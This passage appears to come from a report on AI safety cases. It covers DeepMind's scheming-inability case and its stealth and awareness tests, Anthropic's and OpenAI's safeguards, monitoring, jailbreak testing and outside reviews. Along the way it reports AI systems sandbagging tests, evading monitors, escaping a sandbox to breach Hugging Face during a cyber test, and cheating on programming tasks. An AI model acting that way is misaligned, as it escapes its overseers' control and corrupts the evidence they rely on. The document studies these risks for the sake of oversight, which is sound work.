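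*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that a model would need planning and an awareness of its surroundings to scheme, and that these abilities also make it a better product. So the company's engineers are working, between one safety case and the next, to give the model the abilities that the last case depended on it lacking.

### Safeguards arguments

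Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer can argue that the measures around it prevent the harm, which Buhl and colleagues call a control argument. To argue this about misuse, the developer has to show that its safeguards cover the dangerous requests (coverage) and withstand attempts to get around them (robustness). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the two separately. A filter can be impossible to trick on the topics it was built to catch and still miss a topic that its designers never considered.

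A safeguards argument usually contains an estimate like the following. Suppose there are 100 serious attempts a year to use a model in an attack, 2% of them get past the safeguards, and 1% of those lead to an actual attack. The expected number of incidents is

100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year,

or about one every fifty years. If the true share that gets past the safeguards is 20%, the figure is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. An error by a factor of ten in any of the three inputs changes the answer by the same factor, and nobody has good data on the number of attempts or on how often attackers would succeed.

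The middle figure depends on what counts as an attempt, though it looks the easiest to measure because the developer can hire people to attack the safeguards. If testers find that 2% of requests get through, an attacker who can make 50 independent requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. If one answer were enough, the estimate would rise from 0.02 to 0.64 incidents a year. Account limits and monitoring for repeated attempts can therefore matter as much as the filter.

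The estimate also shows how much testing a strict objective would require. With these inputs, the expected number of incidents a year equals the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. An objective of 0.001 incidents a year would therefore require evidence that no more than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 realistic attacks in a row without a success. The one-in-ten-million figure that Buhl and colleagues use as an example would take about 30 million. No red team can run that many, so a developer with such an objective would have to combine several barriers and show that they do not all fail for the same reason.

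It is hard to show that safeguards fail independently. A trick that gets past one filter may also get past others trained on similar data, and once someone posts it online, any attacker can use it.

Developers can use the same kind of argument when a model might be misaligned. They assume the model is trying to evade its monitors, then test whether it could succeed. The argument requires evidence about people as well as software, including how quickly someone responds to an alert and whether that person has the authority to shut the model down.

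Google's 2026 framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk. This can be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard, and the total risk can rise even though each company can say it added almost none.

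### Arguments from trustworthiness

A developer could instead argue that a model would not cause harm even though it could. This kind of argument would be the most useful for very capable models, which may eventually be able to defeat their safeguards, but it also has the weakest evidence behind it. Buhl and colleagues found no well-established method for supporting such an argument, and they note that by the time developers need one, the models will be more dangerous and mistakes will do more harm.

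A trustworthy model and one that behaves well only when watched can produce the same test results. Feakins and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, cut a model's rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1% by training it to reason about safety rules. The model may have become less inclined to scheme, or better at recognising tests. Examining its internal workings might show which, but researchers can't yet interpret them reliably enough.

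Google's 2026 framework nevertheless allows this argument. When a model reaches the company's level for stealth and situational awareness, Google can accept the risk if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. For now, such a judgement is too weak to support a safety case alone, but it can add some confidence to one that rests mainly on inability or safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' remaining type of argument, in which developers rely on the judgement of AI advisers, has the same weakness because someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy.

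### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the few published by a frontier developer with a step-by-step argument. Its top claim is that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. The argument concerns scheming (the covert pursuit of unintended goals). DeepMind considered three ways a scheming model could do severe damage from inside an AI company: sabotaging code, research or the company's decisions.

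*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reproduces the structure. The case has two main branches:

- **What severe harm requires.** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.
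- **What the model lacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have that level of stealth, or it does not have enough situational awareness. Either would be sufficient, because the first branch says that it needs both.

DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing AI systems to human staff. It argued that ordinary oversight has kept all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model overseen at least as closely would need to be as stealthy as those employees to do the same. For situational awareness, DeepMind relied on published work by AI safety researchers, which it presented as expert consensus.

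The second branch depends on 16 tests, five for stealth and 11 for situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to resolve as many customer support tickets as possible. It can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, but it fails if an overseer catches it. Most of the awareness tests require the model to detect that something in its own set-up is limiting it. For instance, it may have to find and turn off a filter for swear words before it can write an angry email.

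Google gave the model 50 attempts at each test, along with software that helped it plan and reflect. The results in *Gemini 2.5* are for a preview version from March 2025:

| | Tests | Solved | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 5 | 2 | About 44% success at influencing a decision unnoticed and 35% on a second task, both similar to humans; low rates on the other three |
| Situational awareness | 11 | 2 | No success at all on eight; the best result was 42%, on a task where the model had to give itself access to more tools |

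DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, and expected the same of its immediate successors over about four months. Google likewise found in its technical report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the relevant critical level.

The awareness results are the stronger half of the case. Even so, a model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, and a company may run it on far more than 50 tasks. The stealth results are harder to interpret. The model did about as well as people on two of the five tasks, and the claim is only that it falls short of the most skilled people. DeepMind had few human results for comparison, and those varied a lot.

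Having two possible grounds for the conclusion helps, but less than it seems to. If a reviewer were 80% confident that the model lacked the stealth and 80% confident that it lacked the awareness, and the two judgements were independent, the reviewer could be 96% confident that it lacked at least one. But a model that deliberately failed both sets of tests would invalidate both judgements at once, so the reviewer might be no more confident than either set of tests allows alone. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility and several other defeaters. The table lists four of them, with ways a developer could respond.

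| Claim | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans | A model works faster than a person and has more chances to do harm, so it may need less stealth | Set a lower limit for stealth, or show that oversight of AI is stronger than oversight of staff |
| The company will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees people | Commercial pressure may lead it to relax oversight | Limit the case to settings with specific oversight measures |
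| The stealth tests reflect what real scheming would require | The tests may be too difficult or too specific | Add other tests, or explain why failing these shows that the model could not sabotage code or research |
| The model does worse than humans on the tests | It may have recognised the tests or held back | Use methods designed to detect deliberate failure |

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its doubts, since other developers and outsiders could then work on them. But it did not resolve them or estimate how much risk they added, and outside reviewers later judged that the test results only weakly supported the claim about real deployment. The case is a useful worked example of an inability argument, but it does not justify the words "almost certainly".

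Google has continued to run these tests. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, about the same as its predecessor. Google said at the time that it had not linked these results to explicit criteria for accepting risk, because the research was too new. So it had not decided in advance what score would stop a release. Its April 2026 framework classes stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked" level, below the critical ones, so a model that reaches it gets an assessment of the remaining risk but does not automatically need a safety case.

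### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports contain many of the same elements in a looser form. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is organised around numbered claims about sabotage. One is an inability argument that the company's models have only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks. Another is a trustworthiness argument that they lack consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic supports the second claim with an audit of the model's behaviour and with trials of whether the audit could find flaws that researchers had deliberately put in models. It also counts monitoring among its safeguards.

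Anthropic states alongside these claims that it is not highly confident that its tests brought out the models' full ability to carry out sabotage. For both claims, it also considers whether deception could have distorted the evidence. It then describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, starting with a model that quietly does poor work on safety research. A safety engineer would begin with a similar search for hazards.

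A full safety case would also give an explicit argument linking each piece of evidence to a claim, and would either answer each doubt or state a decision to accept it. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic privately admitted that AI might already have doubled the pace of its research, while publicly claiming that it had not. In a safety case, that admission would be a defeater of the public claim, and Anthropic would have to answer it or explain why the doubt was acceptable. The company could still redact the answer, but reviewers with access to the private version would know exactly what to ask.

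A decision can wait until its safety case is good enough, whereas Anthropic's risk reports come out on a schedule and can cover several models, some already in use. Regular reports are better for noticing gradual changes across a company, such as growing reliance on AI to write its code. But a report that comes out after a model is in use can't prevent any harm the model has already done.

### The criticism from safety engineers

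Advocates of AI safety cases often point to the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. That record is relevant only if AI developers follow the practices that produced it, so the complaint that they borrowed the term without the practice also weakens this argument. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who don't follow those practices should use another term for presenting evidence just before release.

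In safety engineering, the written case is the product of a longer process. Engineers first identify hazards and record them in a log. They try to remove each hazard and, where they can't, make it less likely or less severe. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Skipping this process leads to what engineers call paper safety, where the company uses the document to approve decisions it has already made.

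Feakins and colleagues apply the process to a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model gets this knowledge from its pre-training data, which is too large to clean completely. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse most, but not all, dangerous requests, so the developer adds further training and filters. The risk owner has to accept the harmful answers that still get through and any side effects of the training, such as the model flattering its users more. If a team starts its safety case a few weeks before release, it is too late to change the choice of training data, and the team can only record it.

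They also object to writing one safety case for pre-training and another for deployment, because a decision made in pre-training can create a hazard that appears only in deployment. Their sample case covers two hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (when a model only pretends to share its developers' goals), and lists the controls on each during development, at deployment and afterwards.

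Supporters of AI safety cases can reply that the methods are young. Buhl and colleagues described them as early-stage in 2024, and also recommended much of what Feakins and colleagues want. They proposed that developers sketch the argument during development, use it to choose safeguards, and update it after release, for example when someone finds a new way around a filter. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the discussion too brief. They also concede that some quantitative methods from other industries may not work on systems as unpredictable as language models, and that AI has no established standards for deriving safety requirements.

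The reply is fair for some of the gaps. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will scheme, and methods borrowed from aviation won't provide the answer. But a developer needs no new science to keep a log of hazards, name the person who accepts each risk or start the safety case before training, and OpenAI's training guidelines already move some of the paperwork earlier. The critics' proposal is also limited, because the evidence in their sample case comes from the same tests and training methods that AI developers already use. A better structure would show more clearly where that evidence is weak, but it wouldn't make the evidence stronger.

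## Security and deployment safeguards required above a threshold

Once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, the safety case depends on safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, some stop users from misusing the model, and others contain and monitor the model in case it causes harm that nobody asked for. Company frameworks tie these safeguards to capability thresholds in different ways.

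| Framework | Threshold | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | High | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment |
| OpenAI (2025) | Critical | The same, plus safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release |
| Anthropic (2025) | Significant help with known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3: stronger weight security and stronger protection against misuse |
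| Anthropic (current) | Any | A strong argument that the model will not lead to the harm, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to alone |
| Google DeepMind | Any critical level | A supplemental safety case (2026 version); a recommended grade of weight security (2025 version) |

Most of these entries describe a result and leave the choice of measures to the company. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees their decisions. So a developer has some freedom to conclude that its existing safeguards meet the threshold's requirements.

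### Protecting the weights

The other safeguards depend on keeping the weights secure. Filters, account checks and monitors run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copy.

Security specialists grade protection by the attackers it should stop. AI developers often refer to a five-level scale that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2024.

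| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The right security level depends on who would want the model and what they could do with it. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for a model that could help people make biological weapons, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. A thief could use the second model to build better ones. Google DeepMind addressed the level 4 recommendation to the whole industry and did not promise to meet it alone. One company's security achieves less if a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal, but if each company waits for the others, none will reach level 4.

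Anthropic has used its own scale, the AI Safety Levels, in which ASL-3 combines a security standard with a deployment standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began building these protections before any model needed them, because it expected one of its next models to reach the threshold. The security standard is aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

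The core security safeguard is control over who can access the model's weights. Under plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, no employee would have permanent, high-level access. Anyone who needed temporary access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that never expose the weights directly, and company computers would run only approved software. Security staff would also plant fake weights as bait, which would trigger an alert if opened. Honest employees have no reason to open them, so these alerts are unlikely to be false.

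Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second. At ten megabytes per second, copying them would take more than two days, which would give staff much longer to notice.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may only have matched the policy to what the controls could do. But a skilled engineer with legitimate access is one of the more plausible thieves, so a safety case that relies on ASL-3 has to count theft by such insiders as residual risk.

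OpenAI strengthened its weight protection after its August 2026 finding about Astra, including by encrypting the model's checkpoints, the copies saved during training. A late checkpoint may have most of the finished model's abilities but little of its safety training, which makes it a better target than the released version.

Companies test such defences by hiring penetration testers, who try to break in with permission. Anthropic planned to have outside teams simulate several scenarios, including insider attacks and tampering with software suppliers. Developers have good reason not to publish the testers' findings, since thieves could use them, so outsiders largely have to trust what developers say about weight security. The grades also become less reliable as models improve. They are based on the assumption that an attacker's skill depends on people and money, but a criminal group with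 a model as good as Astra at finding flaws might be as capable as a state agency. A developer that met level 3 two years ago may no longer meet it, even if none of its controls has weakened.

### Preventing misuse

Anthropic planned its ASL-3 protections against misuse in four layers: access controls, filters that check each exchange as it happens, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for blocking new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse.

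The filters are classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer. In Anthropic's design, the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so it can cut off an answer before the dangerous part. Checking the output can also catch a harmful answer to a request that looks innocent.

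With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. They work alongside the model's trained refusals and a search for abuse after the fact, so a user who gets past one layer still has to get past the others. For Astra, OpenAI did further work on the refusals.

Harmful requests are rare, which makes even a good filter hard to use. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. The filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

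- harmful exchanges flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- harmless exchanges flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 1,050 is correct. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take more than 800 hours. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change either figure, because it would add, on average, half a correct flag to 10,000 wrong ones.

A second, more careful check helps much more. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 9 harmful exchanges and 100 harmless ones, which a person can review in about nine hours. However, the two checks together miss about one harmful exchange in ten, compared with one in twenty for the first check alone. Anthropic's plans included a similar arrangement, with a small, cheap model scanning everything and a stronger one examining whatever looked suspicious.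 This works well for checks that run after the exchange. When a filter has to block an answer immediately, there is no time for a person to review it, so the developer has to accept more false alarms or more misses.

The filters will raise false alarms far more often for a biologist asking about viruses, or a security engineer looking for flaws in an employer's network, than for someone asking for a recipe. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse.

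Developers deal with this partly through trusted access, relaxing some of the filters after checking who a user is and what the work is for. Anthropic's 2024 plans described considering how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the intended use is. OpenAI has one programme for cyber defence, Daybreak, and one for the life sciences, Rosalind. Identity checks provide information that a classifier does not have, since a defender and an attacker may type the same request. The safety case then has to cover new risks, such as someone stealing a vetted user's account or a vetted organisation employing the wrong person.

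Staged release applies the same idea to a whole model. In September 2026, OpenAI planned a broadly available version of Astra but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. This kept the most dangerous abilities away from most attackers and let OpenAI learn from a few users before admitting more. It also gave OpenAI a commercial interest in admitting more users, because the company saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). A stage protects the public only if the developer decides in advance what evidence will justify moving to the next stage.

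After release, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for harmful users, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 on the company's November safety account. The reviewers look for attacks on computer systems, work on biological weapons and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. They can combine evidence from several accounts, whereas a filter that judges one exchange at a time will miss an attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions.

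### Containing and monitoring the model

Safeguards against misuse by users do not stop a model from causing harm during its own training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, because monitoring that starts only when a developer believes a model is dangerous does not cover models the developer has misjudged.

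In August, OpenAI described new rules for its research environments. Code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox, a space with limited access to other systems. OpenAI also separated its riskier work from the internet, so that breaking into one program or supporting service should not be enough to reach it. It removed shared services that an attacker might exploit, reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges, and began using its own models to attack these barriers continuously.

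The accompanying monitoring has several stages. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

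OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after detection, even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each took one action a minute, they would take 600,000 actions in that hour.

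The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, so OpenAI needs roughly 20 extra chips for every 100 running them. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work, and it is a share of the compute being monitored, not of all the company's computing. It is still a lot of compute, and a competitor that skips the monitoring can use those chips for research.

OpenAI's stage-by-stage approach, set out in November, relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research, because alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend) is not yet dependable enough to prevent harm alone. Frontier models train without an internet connection. A sandbox contains the work, a further layer separates it from the underlying machine, and a barrier surrounds the whole computing cluster. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors now cover everything frontier models produce in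 research, with or without tools. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically.

Internal deployment removes much of that containment. Employees need the model to have access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so its actions can directly affect the systems that OpenAI develops and runs. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves on ordinary tasks. OpenAI can block internal use if the results are bad. It also applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as in the public version and, by default, requires employees who program with its Codex agent to use an automatic check on risky actions.

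Public release brings many more users, some of them hostile, and many more kinds of task. OpenAI runs further attacks on the safeguards, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal deployment. Those alerts provide evidence for the public release, although employees seldom try to misuse the model as an attacker would.

At every stage, someone has to be able to stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all research work in which a model produces output, and it stops the output if the system itself fails. Because the system is central, researchers do not have to build a stop button into each program, which some would forget to do.

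The decision to stop can take much longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September, a model in training made limited contact with the internet. OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but staff did not stop the work for two and a half hours. The delay came from the people responding to the alert. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, August's rule called for a pause within half an hour unless staff could show the alert was false. A safety case that relies on rapid shutdown should therefore include evidence from drills and past incidents of how quickly staff respond, as well as the speed of the switch.

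Monitoring also depends on the model leaving signs of what it is doing. OpenAI checks whether its models leave such signs, both during training and before release. One useful source is the chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it acts, because a model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan to do so. But a model may learn to keep such plans out of its notes, and a monitor that relies on them would then become less useful even if nobody changed it.

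In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists its safeguards for internal use, which include sandboxes, reviews of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and monitoring that runs afterwards. The company assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Safeguards against irreversible harm have to act before the harm occurs. Staff can remove a hidden flaw in code if they find it the next day, but finding a copy of the model's weights on someone else's server the next day is too late.

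### How developers judge whether safeguards are enough

Developers usually test safeguards by paying people to defeat them. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions, because an attacker planning a weapon would need many answers. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak.

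That sounds like a lot of testing, but it leaves room for a determined team. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about one per 1,000 hours. Ten attackers working full time put in about 1,600 hours in four weeks. At that rate, their chance of success would be

1 − *e*^(−1,600/1,000) ≈ 80%.

The true rate could be much lower. But to show with 95% confidence that such a team had no more than a 10% chance of succeeding in four weeks, the developer would need about 45,000 hours of testing without a success. Testers may also be more or less skilled than real attackers, and the number of hours doesn't account for that.

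The early version also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic built a more usable one and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The share that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by an estimated 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public trial that February, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four got the model to answer all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

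These results support the claim that classifiers make misuse much harder, but contradict any claim that they make it impossible. A developer also has to say which version it tested, because the version that resisted 3,000 hours of attacks was stricter than the one people could actually use. A safety case for the usable version could not assume that it would resist attacks equally well.

A bypass rate such as 4.4% describes one collection of attacks, and a single new jailbreak can raise it to nearly 100% for anyone who knows the method. The evidence that a safeguard is adequate therefore includes how quickly the developer can repair it. Anthropic planned to retrain its classifiers quickly after each discovery and, when it could not do so immediately, to adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

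Companies also offer bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Bounties bring in people with ideas that employees may not have, but a month with few reports may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the reward is too small. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as much as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

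Automated testing makes it practical to run tens of thousands of hours of attacks, so it could close much of the gap in the calculation above. It could also help attackers, who can build such systems with other companies' models. Anthropic made the comparison itself, on one set of classifiers, and the result does not show how many jailbreaks both the automated system and the bounty hunters missed.

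OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. This improvement does not show that the safeguards are sufficient, because Astra is also more dangerous if misused. If a jailbreak becomes half as likely to succeed but a successful one does three times the harm, the expected harm rises by half. A safety case for a Critical model needs an absolute standard, such as how much effort a jailbreak must take, and a reason why that much is enough.

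To test monitoring, people or models play a misbehaving agent and try to escape notice. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Developers can run such tests themselves by adding known examples of bad behaviour to ordinary work and counting how many the monitor catches. The quality of the examples limits what the result can show, and nobody has a reliable sample of how a capable model would behave if it were seriously trying to hide.

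In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that, with its safeguards, catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment was "likely to be mitigated". For severe, undiscovered misalignment that affected all of a model's behaviour, it claimed only that mitigation was "somewhat likely". That claim is too weak to support a conclusion of low risk on its own, so the conclusion also depends on Anthropic's argument that such misalignment was very unlikely.

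## Who reviews from outside and how independent they are

When Anthropic judges that its own safeguards are good enough, it has a commercial interest in the answer, and so does every other developer. Outside reviewers are supposed to correct for that. But people apply the word "independent" both to a team reading a published paper and to evaluators with desks in the developer's office. A reader can compare such arrangements by asking:

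- who chooses the reviewer, and who pays
- what the reviewer may see
- whether the reviewer may publish
- whether the developer can redact or delay the findings
- whether the verdict binds anyone.

Good answers to these questions make a useful review more likely but do not guarantee one, because the reviewer still has to examine the safety case carefully.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a separate defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

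Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, published an official review of the Nimrod's loss in October 2009. He concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. He believed a competent safety case would have found this danger and prevented the accident. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ supported the result without reading any of BAE's reports. People at all three organisations treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

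QinetiQ was formally an independent reviewer, since it was a separate company from BAE and its job was to check BAE's work. But nobody had made its role clear, and it asked no awkward questions at the meeting where the ministry accepted the safety case. A reviewer's signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined the argument. A list of the reviewer's specific doubts, with the developer's answers, is much better evidence.

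### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

An outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case was published in April 2026. Six people worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London, and had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance. Some of them had not worked on safety cases before.

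The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified what its top claim meant before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents. They were unusually independent because they had picked the case themselves and DeepMind had no control over their conclusions, but they could see no more than any other reader.

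The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that builds on the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation. It requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then checked the case's purpose and scope, tested its logic claim by claim, and worked out ways the model could cause severe harm. Finally, it weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case fails. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe because a safety case's writers tend to look for confirmation that it is safe.

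One basic problem was that the safety case did not define "severe harm," which DeepMind claimed Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause by scheming. In other work, DeepMind had described such harm as significant harm to humanity and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

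The scope was also unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. A model that helps to maintain Android has far more opportunity to do damage than one that a few researchers use for experiments. DeepMind did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that reviewers cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing how much harm is possible.

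The reviewers then attacked the claim that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two accidents:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in Britain alone were $2 billion or more.
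- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

In both the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike cases, a single change got through ordinary controls and caused damage within hours, without anyone needing to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion limit, so it is a weaker example than they suggest. DeepMind could also reply that both cases were mistakes, whereas its claim was about deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could make the same change and call it a mistake, so the CrowdStrike example seriously weakens DeepMind's argument.

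DeepMind labelled its support for the oversight claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy between models and employees. For the claim that a model would need situational awareness, the cited papers showed at most that awareness matters to safety and comes in degrees, not that DeepMind had picked the right minimum level.

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely those results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without the dangerous ability fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 50% of the time, because it may hold back or the tests may miss the skill. A reviewer who started at even odds would then be about 66% confident that a failing model lacked the ability. If a capable model failed only 5% of the time, that confidence would be 95%. The reviewers gave no such figures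 because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests too similar. They judged that the results gave moderate support for what the tests measured directly and weak support for the claim about real use.

Their counter-cases also covered problems beyond this one model. They argued that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes decision, that human overseers get tired and trust machines too much, and that a developer must also show that its own organisation works safely. They also warned that one model, or staff who rely on it too heavily, could weaken the company's defences in ways that a later model could exploit.

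The reviewers did not run the model, so they could not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had unpublished hazard analyses. Without those analyses, and with so many doubts unresolved, they could not estimate the remaining risk or how confident anyone should be in the top claim. The review also came too late to affect the release. DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for about four months, and the review appeared the following year.

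The reviewers spent time reconstructing hazards and a system description that DeepMind could have supplied. They wrote that direct contact with the company would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for what was missing. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and open-sourcing its tests, and they worried that criticism might discourage other developers from doing the same.

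### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much better access to Anthropic, but on terms that gave Anthropic more control. For its first review, which covered the pilot sabotage report, METR (2025) saw redacted and unredacted drafts and got more evidence in writing and in conversation. It judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, gives the most detailed account of how such a review works. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft on 11 February 2026, along with a draft of an internal review. Over the next three weeks, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, partly through a shared Slack channel. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can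 see which objections Anthropic answered.

METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it was less satisfied with the argument. Anthropic had claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR was uncertain about this because the model might have recognised that scenarios were artificial, and because METR knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For example, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

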